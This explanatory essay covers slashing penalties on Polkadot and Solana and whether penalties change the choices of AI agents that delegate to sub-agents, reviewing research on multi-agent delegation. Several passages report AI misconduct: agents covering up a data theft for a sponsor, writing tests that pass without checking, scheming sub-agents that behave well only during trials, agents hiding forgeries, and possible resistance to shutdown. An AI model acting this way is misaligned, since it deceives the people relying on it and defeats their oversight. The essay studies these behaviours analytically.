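The penalty rises steeply because a single offence is probably an accident, typically caused by an operator who copies a validator's keys to a second machine and leaves both running. Many offences at once look like an attack. The formula therefore gives nominators a reason to avoid validators that are likely to fail together, which an ordinary penalty per failure does not.

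Cevallos explains that Polkadot slashes a percentage of the stake instead of a fixed sum so that the penalty doesn't push nominators towards popular validators. Suppose a nominator with 10,000 DOT can back a popular validator with 2 million DOT behind it or a less popular one with 1 million. If the fine were always 20,000 DOT, the nominator would lose 100 DOT with the first and 200 DOT with the second. A 1 percent slash costs the nominator 100 DOT in either case. Polkadot also pays validators roughly equally for equal work, so the less popular validator earns more for each DOT behind it. The designers wanted nominators to shift gradually towards such validators because this spreads power more widely.

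In *Slashing across eras with NPoS*, Burdges, Habermeier and Cevallos also hoped that a slash would make nominators reconsider their choices. They treated a slashed nominator's judgment as flawed, so they proposed cancelling all nominations of the offending validator and having later elections ignore some of the nominator's remaining stake until it updated its list of validators. They thought the ignored amount should be one or two times the loss, so a nominator that lost 225 DOT would have another 225 or 450 DOT ignored.

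Burdges and colleagues also noticed that shared penalties let a validator operator extort its nominators. An operator with very little stake of its own could attract nominations, then threaten to misbehave unless the nominators pay. It would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat. The researchers' rules for combining slashes limit the damage but can't rule out such extortion.

### Why a small holder would not check

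The penalty for ordinary failures was tiny. Polkadot had 600 active validators in mid-2026, and with that many the formula gives a slash of 0.0025 percent for an isolated offence, less than the documented minimum. A nominator with 10,000 DOT would lose 0.25 DOT. Before the June 2026 reforms took effect, the same nominator earned about 1.15 DOT a day after an average commission of 24 percent, so the slash would have cost about five hours' earnings.

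A larger slash still gives a small holder little reason to study validators. Suppose a fifth of validators are careless. Each year a careless validator has a 5 percent chance of a 1 percent slash, and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. These invented figures are generous to slashing, because a 1 percent slash would require 20 of the 600 validators to offend together. A nominator with 1,000 DOT has 10 DOT to lose. By the earlier condition, a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than

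$$10 \times (0.05 - 0.01) \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.064 \text{ DOT}$$

That is about 26 cents at $4 per DOT, roughly the price in August 2025, and too little to justify even a few minutes of reading about a validator's security. But switching to a validator whose commission is 10 percentage points lower would earn the same nominator about 5.5 DOT a year, and commissions are easy to look up.

The average validator had about 1.4 million DOT behind it, which could come from 1,400 nominators with 1,000 DOT each. A single check of the validator on behalf of them all would be worth making if it cost less than about 90 DOT, but each nominator would rather somebody else paid for it. A holder with 1.4 million DOT of its own doesn't have this problem, so slashing gives large holders a much better reason to check than small ones.

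### The end of slashing for nominators

Until June 2026, Polkadot did not require validators to stake anything themselves. Referendum 1890, which took effect on June 12, set a minimum of 10,000 DOT. The next measure, *Staking Parameter & Budget Configuration Update*, took effect on June 29. It introduced rewards for validators that stake more of their own money, set all commissions to zero, and let anyone remove validators below the minimum.

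Referendum 1910 followed in July, ending the slashing of nominators and cutting the delay for withdrawing their stake from 28 days to about two. *Staking Updates! Nominators no longer slashable & 2 day unbonding*, the announcement of the change, explains that the long delay had mainly kept stake available for slashing in case an offence was discovered late. Validators can still have their own stake slashed.

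The referendum text, *Staking Configuration Update*, argues that validators now have enough of their own money at risk that the network no longer needs to risk nominators' money too. It doesn't discuss whether slashing nominators had made them choose validators more carefully, or whether they would choose less carefully without it. *Polkadot Staking Changes*, an earlier plan for the reforms, presents the end of nominator slashing as compensation for lower rewards.

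Ten thousand DOT is less than 1 percent of the stake behind an average validator. *DAP staking changes significantly reduced Polkadot's security*, a critique posted on Polkadot's forum in July, calculates that if a third of the validators attacked the network together, they would risk losing about 2 million DOT to slashing under the new rule. (DAP is the pool from which Polkadot distributes new tokens.) Under the old rule, even the third with the least at stake would have risked about 224 million.

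Jonas Gehrlein, a researcher at the Web3 Foundation who had argued for the reforms, replied that a validator tempted by a bribe cares about its own losses, not its nominators'. It would lose its own stake and the income it would have earned had the network not expelled it, which he values at about 40 million DOT for the cheapest third of validators. Nominators' losses would deter such a validator only if nominators watched it or could punish it, and Gehrlein says neither is true. He also says there is strong evidence that nominators choose validators almost entirely for yield, but his reply gives no figures on their choices.

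This answer works well for validators that other people back, but less well for an attacker that backs its own. Gehrlein says the reforms raised what such an attacker must risk from almost nothing to about 2 million DOT, because validators previously needed no stake of their own. But under the old rule, the attacker's DOT could be slashed even if it staked them as a nominator. Now it can keep 10,000 DOT in each validator and the rest in nominator accounts that the network can't slash. Companies do much the same when they give risky work to a subsidiary with few assets.

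According to the critique itself, the security function of slashing nominators never depended on their being at fault. Neither side's position therefore depends on slashing having improved anyone's choice of validator.

According to the critique, the Cosmos network slashes backers along with their validator, while Tezos has exempted ordinary delegated tokens since 2018. In 2024 Tezos added a form of staking that exposes outside backers to slashing, and in 2025 it cut the voting weight of exempt tokens to a third and raised the rewards for slashable tokens to three times those for exempt ones. Tezos holders can therefore choose whether to bear the risk. The slashable option might attract holders who are better at judging validators, much as the larger bonus in Kolkata drew more recommendations from good puzzle solvers, but it might simply attract people who want higher returns.

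### Polkadot nominators' choices before and after

Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of nominators' choices before and after Referendum 1910. The best available evidence concerns the 67 validators whose removal stalled the election in June. Each had staked less than 10,000 DOT of its own, and most had staked nothing. Nominators had put about 96.6 million DOT behind them, or 11 percent of all the stake in the election, even though they could still lose money through slashing.

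Slashing had evidently not led these nominators to insist that a validator risk its own money. They may have chosen well anyway. An operator can hold its stake in a separate nominator account, so a validator with no stake of its own may still belong to someone with a lot to lose. Some nominators may also have known and trusted the operators. A careful nominator would want to know whether these 67 validators committed more offences than others, but the figures don't show this.

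The average backing of the 67 validators was about 1.44 million DOT, almost exactly the average for all 600. This similarity is partly a result of the election, which evens out the totals by distributing each nominator's stake among the validators on its list so as to support the least-backed ones. It therefore doesn't show that nominators ignored validators' own stakes entirely. The nominators' original lists would be much better evidence of what they wanted.

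The early figures after the reforms don't show whether nominators compared validators carefully either. Total stake in the election fell from about 862 million to 811 million DOT when the 67 validators left, then rose to 838 million within a few days. Some nominators may have moved to other validators, but they had to do so to keep earning from that stake, however carefully they chose.

Even a longer series would be hard to interpret, because within about a month Polkadot ended slashing for nominators, introduced the minimum stake, nearly halved the daily payout to stakers and abolished commissions. Nominators might now focus more on reliability because they can no longer compare commissions, or less because lower rewards make any effort less worthwhile. A more convincing test would compare large and small nominators, since slashing gave the large ones much more reason to check. If slashing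 worked, the large nominators' choices should worsen more after the reform.

The forum post *Staking APY is misleading* predicts that nominators will choose validators less well, because they already failed to vote out bad ones and now have even less reason to care. It offers no data, but the prediction follows if slashing had any effect on their choices. Nominators still have some reason to choose well, since they lose rewards when their validator performs badly.

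### How Solana's backers respond to price and outages

On Solana, another large network, the backers of an unreliable validator lose rewards for the votes it misses but keep their principal. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) examined what those backers respond to, using data on 2,060 validators from December 2024 to March 2026. The data is divided into epochs, Solana's periods of about two days.

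They recorded when a validator changed its commission or stopped voting reliably, then checked whether the stake behind it was higher one epoch later and again after up to 20 epochs. They used statistical models to estimate how much each event changes the chance that the stake grows.

| Event | Change in chance of stake growth after one epoch | Change in chance of gaining backers after one epoch |
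|---|---|---|
| Commission rises | −20 points | −14 points |
| Commission falls | +19 points | −2 points |
| Outage continues | −13 points | −10 points |
| Outage ends | +7 points | −4 points |

The starting chances differ because the samples are different. For stake growth, the starting chance was 47 percent without a commission change and 57 percent without an outage.

Sokoto and colleagues conclude that backers respond far more strongly to commissions than to reliability. The one-epoch results support a weaker claim, because the difference between 20 and 13 points is modest and only 116 of the outages were still continuing. The gap is wider after 20 epochs, with falls of 19 and 6 points, but by then the sample included only nine validators with a continuing outage. Outages were also rare among validators that stayed in the network, so most backers seldom had to react to one.

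Some of these changes in stake may not reflect anyone's choice. Solana automatically adds rewards to a backer's stake, so a validator's total can grow without new backers. A validator that stops voting earns no rewards, and one that raises its commission to 100 percent keeps all its voting rewards, so either one's stake can stop growing even if no backer leaves. Counting backers instead of stake avoids this problem, and by that measure the responses to a higher commission and a continuing outage are even closer, at 14 and 10 points.

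In a separate comparison of validators by their lasting characteristics, a typical validator had a 29 percent chance of ending the study with more stake than it started with. Validators approved by the Solana Foundation's delegation program, which supports new validators that meet performance requirements, were 32 percentage points more likely to gain stake and 25 points more likely to gain backers.

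Backers may see the Foundation's approval as a sign of quality. But the program also matches part of an approved validator's stake with its own tokens, which directly raises the total, and the Foundation's account may count as another backer. The analysis uses total stake and the total number of backers, so it can't show how many other people backed a validator because the Foundation had approved it.

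These are all associations. For example, a validator might raise its commission because it is already in trouble, and backers might leave because of the trouble rather than the higher commission. Sokoto and colleagues say that their models identify signals associated with growth but don't prove that backers look at those signals.

Solana is also not a controlled comparison for Polkadot, because the two networks differ in their rewards, their ways of assigning stake and the tools that backers use, and no group of Solana backers in the study faced slashing. The difference between losing only rewards and losing stake may also be smaller than it sounds. At an annual return of 3.5 percent, one missed epoch costs a Solana backer about 0.02 percent of its stake, which is more than Polkadot's formula took for an isolated offence. The two networks differed most in what backers would lose in a mass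 failure.

### When somebody else chooses the validator

Many small holders on Solana don't pay close attention. Sokoto and colleagues found 309 validators that had switched between commissions of 0 and 100 percent, possibly to attract backers and then keep all the voting rewards of those who didn't notice. Two changed their commission more than 170 times each. Some backers earned over 5 percent a year while others earned 3 percent or less. People who overlook a commission change that takes their voting rewards are unlikely to study how a validator protects its keys.

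Other holders leave the choice of validator to an intermediary. Stake pools and liquid-staking services collect tokens from many holders and divide them among validators, and an exchange can do the same with its customers' deposits. Pools and liquid-staking services control about 10 percent of Solana's stake, and exchanges control about 8 percent. Another 17 percent comes from delegation programs such as the Foundation's. Holders who use pools or exchanges earn close to the median return, avoiding the worst validators but giving up the chance to choose better than average.

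An intermediary can afford to check validators because it spreads the cost over many holders. This solves the problem of the 1,400 nominators who would each rather leave a check that costs 90 DOT to somebody else. But if the network slashes the pool's tokens, the members bear the loss, while the manager who chose the validator may lose only some fees and reputation. Members then need to choose their manager carefully, but a member with 1,000 tokens has no more reason to study managers than it had to study validators. Requiring the manager to take the first part of any loss would penalize the party that chose the validator.

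Polkadot itself may have pushed small holders towards pools. Sokoto and colleagues note that the minimum stake for earning rewards by nominating validators directly was high and unpredictable, so most small holders used pools instead. Many of the people exposed to slashing before July 2026 may therefore never have picked a validator.

A few large accounts matter much more than the small holders. About 600,000 accounts backed validators on Solana by the end of the study, but 10 to 17 of them were enough to control a third of the stake. Some of those belong to pools or exchanges that act for thousands of people. On Polkadot, a single nominator backs about 17.5 percent of the active validators, according to an estimate in the forum critique. A penalty that changed how these few accounts behave could considerably improve the choice of validators, even if every small holder ignored it.

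## Whether a penalty reaches the decision of an AI delegator

A Polkadot nominator picked its validators and lost its own tokens if one of them broke the rules. When the delegator is software, one party may make the choice while another bears the loss. The purchasing agent in the valve case picks the vetter, but the company that runs the agent pays any penalty, either directly or from an account it has set up for the agent.

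The penalty can still change which vetter the agent hires next time. The company can pay it and then change the agent's instructions, training, permissions or list of approved vetters. Or the agent itself can weigh the penalty when it decides whether to check a vetter.

### From a failure to a different choice

A penalty works through the company only if somebody discovers the forged certificate, traces it to the vetting and makes the company pay. The company then has to recognise that its agent hires carelessly, find a change that would make the agent hire better, and get the agent to comply.

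One change to the software affects every later job, so even an expensive change can pay for itself. At a saving of $372.50 per job, a company whose agent places a thousand jobs a month could spend $100,000 on a good trial for vetters and recover the money after about 270 jobs. The prospect of penalties is reason enough to build the trial before any failure occurs.

The company can't respond this way if it doesn't control the choice. It may rent the agent from a provider that decides how the agent picks vetters, or the agent may not reliably follow instructions. Slow feedback also hurts a company that learns only from experience. If forgeries take six months to surface, the agent will have placed another 6,000 jobs by then, with about 336 more failures from careless hiring than there would have been with checking.

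For a penalty to work through the agent's own reasoning, the agent has to know about the penalty when it chooses, and its objective has to include the loss. A language model doesn't learn anything merely because money leaves an account. Somebody has to put the loss into its instructions or memory, or use it in training. Let $w$ be the weight that the agent gives to a dollar of expected penalty, compared with a dollar spent on checking. The earlier condition for checking becomes

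$$w\,dL\,(b-g)\,q(1-q) > c$$

An agent trained only to buy cheaply and quickly has a $w$ of zero, so no penalty will make it check. If $w$ is one tenth, the smallest penalty that makes an agent check rises from about $3,348 to about $33,500.

An agent can easily escape a penalty attached to its identity, such as a ban, by taking a new name. The new websites where AI agents find work are easy to join, do limited verification and still have underdeveloped reputation systems, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). A company can rename its agent to escape a bad reputation, but the company would still be subject to a court judgment.

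### Kolt's doubts about conventional controls

Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling agents may not work on AI. Financial incentives rely on self-interest, and he quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. Other AI agents could do the costly monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and detecting a problem doesn't prevent or punish it.

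Kolt also doubts that the usual methods of enforcement would work on AI agents. Shutting an agent down may be costly if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Fines and prison deter people because they value money and freedom, which AI agents don't value by default. Damage to its reputation won't deter an agent that is indifferent to it.

A developer could try to build an agent that values its own money, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. Human agents sometimes betray their clients because they have interests of their own, and the AI agent would have the same conflict. A purchasing agent that wanted to protect its balance might check its vetters more carefully, but it might also conceal a forgery it discovered too late.

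An agent can respond to a penalty without wanting money. Navigation software avoids toll roads because its programmers made tolls count as a cost. Lemley and Casey accept this, and say that deterrence works on a robot only if its algorithm includes the cost of the penalty. With a language model, a sentence in the instructions might be enough. But somebody has to write that sentence, and the company's main reason to do so is to avoid losing money. So a penalty that works through the agent's reasoning usually depends on a person who is already responding to the penalty.

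It would be safer to tell the agent to minimise the client's loss instead of its own penalty, because hiding a failure doesn't reduce the client's loss. But the company may not want to. Suppose each failure costs the client $10,000, the penalty is the same amount, and only a tenth of failures come to light. Each $150 check then prevents an average of $448 in losses to the client but saves the company only about $45 in penalties, so a company that cared only about its own costs would tell the agent not to check.

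### Liability for the people behind the agent

Kolt proposes imposing liability on the people and companies that develop and operate AI agents, who do respond to financial penalties. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting AI agents trade on blockchains, predicts that a human sponsor with full liability would keep its agent under tight control, and treats this as a drawback because it limits what the agent can do. But a client worried about careless hiring may want that control.

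The same proposal would begin with liability for sponsors and gradually move towards insurance and stakes that the agents post themselves. This could weaken the incentive to check, because a sponsor can rewrite its agent's instructions after a loss, whereas an agent that loses its stake may carry on as before. The stake would still work if the sponsor owned the money and wanted it back.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, gives an example of tight control over delegation. To study delegation in long coding tasks, its developers let a parent agent hand one limited piece of work to a child agent. The parent could call only two kinds of specialist, the children could not delegate further, and the developers prompted the parent to verify important details in a child's report before relying on them. A liable company could impose the same restrictions on a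 purchasing agent, although the developers did not adopt them to avoid a penalty.

Changing the agent's training is riskier. The *K2-Horizon* developers also had an agent write practice tasks and the tests that graded them. In early runs, it often wrote tests that passed without checking anything. If a company rewarded its purchasing agent for every completed trial of a vetter, the agent could learn to run trials that every vetter passes.

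### When the company cannot foresee the choice

A company can restrict its agent's choices only if it realises that the agent will make them. Some agents delegate without being asked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed large collections of documents under prompts that neither required nor prohibited sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74, while Claude Opus 5 never did. A company that switched from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 could therefore start using sub-agents without changing its instructions.

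But the company doesn't need to predict which vetter the agent will hire each time. If a pilot of several hundred jobs shows that about 7.6 percent fail, it can work out whether requiring a trial would be worth the cost. It can also forbid delegation or limit the agent to vetters that the company has tested itself. Liability is much less effective when the company can neither restrict the choice nor estimate how often it goes wrong, as might happen after a model update or when a new kind of forgery appears. A company that must pay for every failure can then only raise its price, insure itself or use the agent less.

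Under a negligence rule, the company running the purchasing agent might not have to pay at all. Kolt notes that the Restatement of Agency limits a principal's liability for carelessness to foreseeable harm, and he questions whether this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Under that limit, a company could reduce its liability by not finding out what its agent does. If liability depended on control, the company could reduce it by giving up control, as companies can under the rules for contractors and parent companies. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The company could be liable on both grounds, since it can run a pilot and may be able to afford the damages.

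Gabison and Xian argue that imposing liability only on an orchestrator, the agent that divides work among others, gives nobody an incentive to improve the sub-agents. This is too strong if the orchestrator can choose among competing providers, because a provider whose sub-agents keep failing will lose business. It is more convincing if every available sub-agent has the same weakness, or if the orchestrator can't tell which one failed. They also note that a person has less control over sub-agents than over the orchestrator, and that the orchestrator can more easily mislead the person, since its reports may be all the person sees.

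### Who can be made to pay now

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The company running the purchasing agent therefore can't escape liability in California just by showing that the software picked the vetter on its own.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who otherwise wouldn't be. The injured party still needs a valid claim, and the company can dispute causation, argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. Under a negligence rule, the company may avoid paying if it couldn't have foreseen the agent's choice of vetter.

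The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put more of the loss on developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law, a visitor injured by a leaking valve might have a claim against the developer of the model behind the purchasing agent. The manufacturer might not have one, because it was the agent's client and so may not count as a third party.

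It matters which company pays, because each can change different things. The developer can train its model to check sub-agents, which affects every business that uses the model, but it probably knows nothing about valve certificates. The company running the purchasing agent can test vetters and keep a list of good ones, but it usually can't retrain the model. If only the developer is liable, the company that knows most about the vetters has little reason to use that knowledge, unless its contract with the developer makes it bear some of the loss.

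### Sub-agents with private information or goals of their own

The cases so far assume that the vetter may be incompetent but isn't devious. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that systems of AI agents raise the same two problems as human delegation. A sub-agent may know things that its delegator doesn't, and it may have goals that its delegator doesn't share. They borrow two terms from economics: adverse selection, when a sub-agent hides what kind of agent it is before the delegator chooses it, and moral hazard, when it hides what it does afterwards.

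Private information is almost unavoidable when one language model delegates to another. Each model can take in only a limited amount of text and can't read another's internal calculations, and a sub-agent usually reports its conclusions without all the reasoning behind them. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the main agent hands searches to sub-agents to limit how much text it takes in, so it can't observe how they reached their results. If a report cites no sources, the main agent can't tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one. It could read everything the sub-agents read, but then it would gain little by delegating.

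A delegator's ignorance alone does no harm if the sub-agent reports honestly. Rauba and colleagues worry about scheming, in which an AI system deliberately withholds or distorts information to pursue a goal of its own. They classify scheming as adverse selection if the agent behaves well until somebody trusts it with important work, and as moral hazard if it is already cheating and concealing the evidence.

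Checking is much less useful when an agent behaves well only during trials. If nine in ten bad vetters recognise a trial and behave well during it, the smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile rises tenfold. If all of them do, no penalty would make checking worthwhile, and the delegator has to rely on supervision instead.

Rauba and colleagues would respond with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties behave as the designer wants. They illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a worker digs. A $100 bonus for a large find makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. Paying a vetter only for success can make it careful in much the same way.

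The bonus works because the worker wants the money. Rauba and colleagues argue that language-model agents fit such incentive models better than people do, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But an agent can optimise its objective perfectly and still ignore a bonus that the objective doesn't include. If a scheming vetter mainly wants to avoid replacement, threatening to replace it may work where a fine would not, though the threat would also give it more reason to hide its mistakes.

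Mechanism design can also restrict what agents can do, which works regardless of their goals. A delegator can stop the vetter from altering the supplier files by giving it read-only access, but it still needs another way to find out whether the vetter read the files properly. The paper is a theoretical argument without experiments, and it leaves open what a contract between two language models would mean.

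### Experiments with language-model delegators

No published experiment appears to have varied the penalty that a language-model delegator faces and measured whether it checks sub-agents before choosing one. The closest studies each test part of the question.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, tested whether agents behave better when told they are responsible. They placed language models in 16 invented dilemmas in finance, healthcare, computer security and coding. In one, a security agent that must report on a government system has found a large data theft, but disclosing it could cost the agent's maker a $1.2 billion contract. The agent has six tools, three for acting properly and three for a cover-up. The table shows how often runs ended in misconduct under different prompts.

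| Prompt | Runs ending in misconduct |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with an explicit order to put the sponsor's interests first | 70.3% |
| Baseline plus a notice that the agent is fully responsible | 57.6% |
| Baseline plus a notice that the user is responsible | 76.9% |
| Baseline plus an instruction to follow the rules whatever the outcome | 65.6% |
| A vaguer goal of creating value for the sponsor | 44.2% |

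The notice of responsibility reduced misconduct by about 13 percentage points, so a stated penalty can affect what a language model does. The threatened penalties were audits, reduced privileges or termination, not a loss of money. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the severity of the threat, so the result doesn't show whether a harsher penalty would have reduced misconduct more. The notice that made the user responsible also told the agent to carry out the user's instructions, and that alone could explain the rise in misconduct.

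Replacing the order to put the sponsor first reduced misconduct twice as much as the notice did. A company may therefore reduce misconduct more by rewriting a bad instruction than by keeping it and threatening the agent. These figures may not apply to current models, because misconduct in the main experiment ranged from 22 percent for GPT-5.1 to 98 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and both models are about a year old. The ten models in that experiment averaged 74 percent, so the 70.3 percent baseline probably comes from a different set of runs.

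None of those agents had to choose another agent, but Erlei and Meub (2026) studied such a choice in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers. Each market had four buyers and four expert sellers. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller could tell which it was. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only small problems, while a full treatment cost 6 and solved either kind. A buyer gained 10 points if the seller solved the problem and otherwise lost the price it had paid.

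The buyers couldn't inspect a seller, but in some markets they could infer its incentives from its prices. Suppose sellers must charge the listed price of the treatment they provide. A seller that charges 3 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one earns 1 point either way, so it has no reason to cheat, and a buyer gains 5 points on average. A seller that charges 4 and 6 has the same average list price, but it earns 2 points on the cheap treatment and nothing on the full one, so it will always provide the cheap one, and a buyer gains only 1 point on average.

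The GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked at how high the prices were and ignored what they could infer from the difference between them. In single encounters, many declined to buy at all. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most buyers came back, but the sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about others. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had no consistent effect on the sellers' honesty. So the buyers responded to a possible loss by staying away or looking for low prices, but they didn't get better at choosing whom to trust.

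Erlei and Meub also tested a rule they call liability, which made it impossible for sellers to provide an inadequate treatment. The rule prevented sellers from leaving problems unsolved, but this result shows the effect of a restriction, not of a penalty.

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market that looks more like delegation. Its 25 agents ran on five small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents posted real coding, data and office tasks and chose contractors by price, reputation and proposed approach. The hiring agent had to pay the contractor half its bid and decided how much of the rest to pay for the result.

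These agents recognised excellent work and obvious failures but judged mediocre work badly. Among tasks that scored above zero but below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. They also underpaid for 14 percent of adequate work. When Liu and colleagues showed the agents which model each contractor used, the agents traded much more within their own model family, but the quality of the work did not improve.

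One of the market's rules resembled a harsh penalty. Normally the market removed its poorest agent every six rounds and copied its richest. When it removed three agents every three rounds, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. The rule punished agents for low earnings from any cause and left them less time to build up a record, so the result is weak evidence about a penalty for a contractor's failure, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

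Other work suggests that language models may check less once they have delegated. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a main agent had to answer questions from a store of information, some of it misleading. It averaged 6.3 tool-use turns when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it used a sub-agent. Some of that drop is the work it had handed over, and the paper offers reduced checking only as a hypothesis. When the sub-agent was the same strong model as the main agent, the system made no more errors than that model did alone. Errors increased as the sub-agent became weaker.

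Asking AI delegators whether a penalty affects their decisions is not a reliable way to find out. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared how language models assigned responsibility for joint decisions with how far they had compromised with their partners, and found the two largely unrelated. A purchasing agent that says it accepts full responsibility for its vetters may check them no more carefully than one that doesn't.

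Researchers already have most of what a direct test would need. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace, lets agents inspect goods before they buy, but it varies their instructions, not their penalties. *SwarmBench* (2026) scores whether a main agent considered the available descriptions of other models before giving one of them a task. An experiment could offer a delegator a $150 check and randomly vary the stated penalty. With the figures used earlier, an agent that minimises its expected costs should never check at $3,000 and always check at $4,000. If it checked equally often at both, raising the penalty would have had no effect, and its checking would come from habit or instructions.
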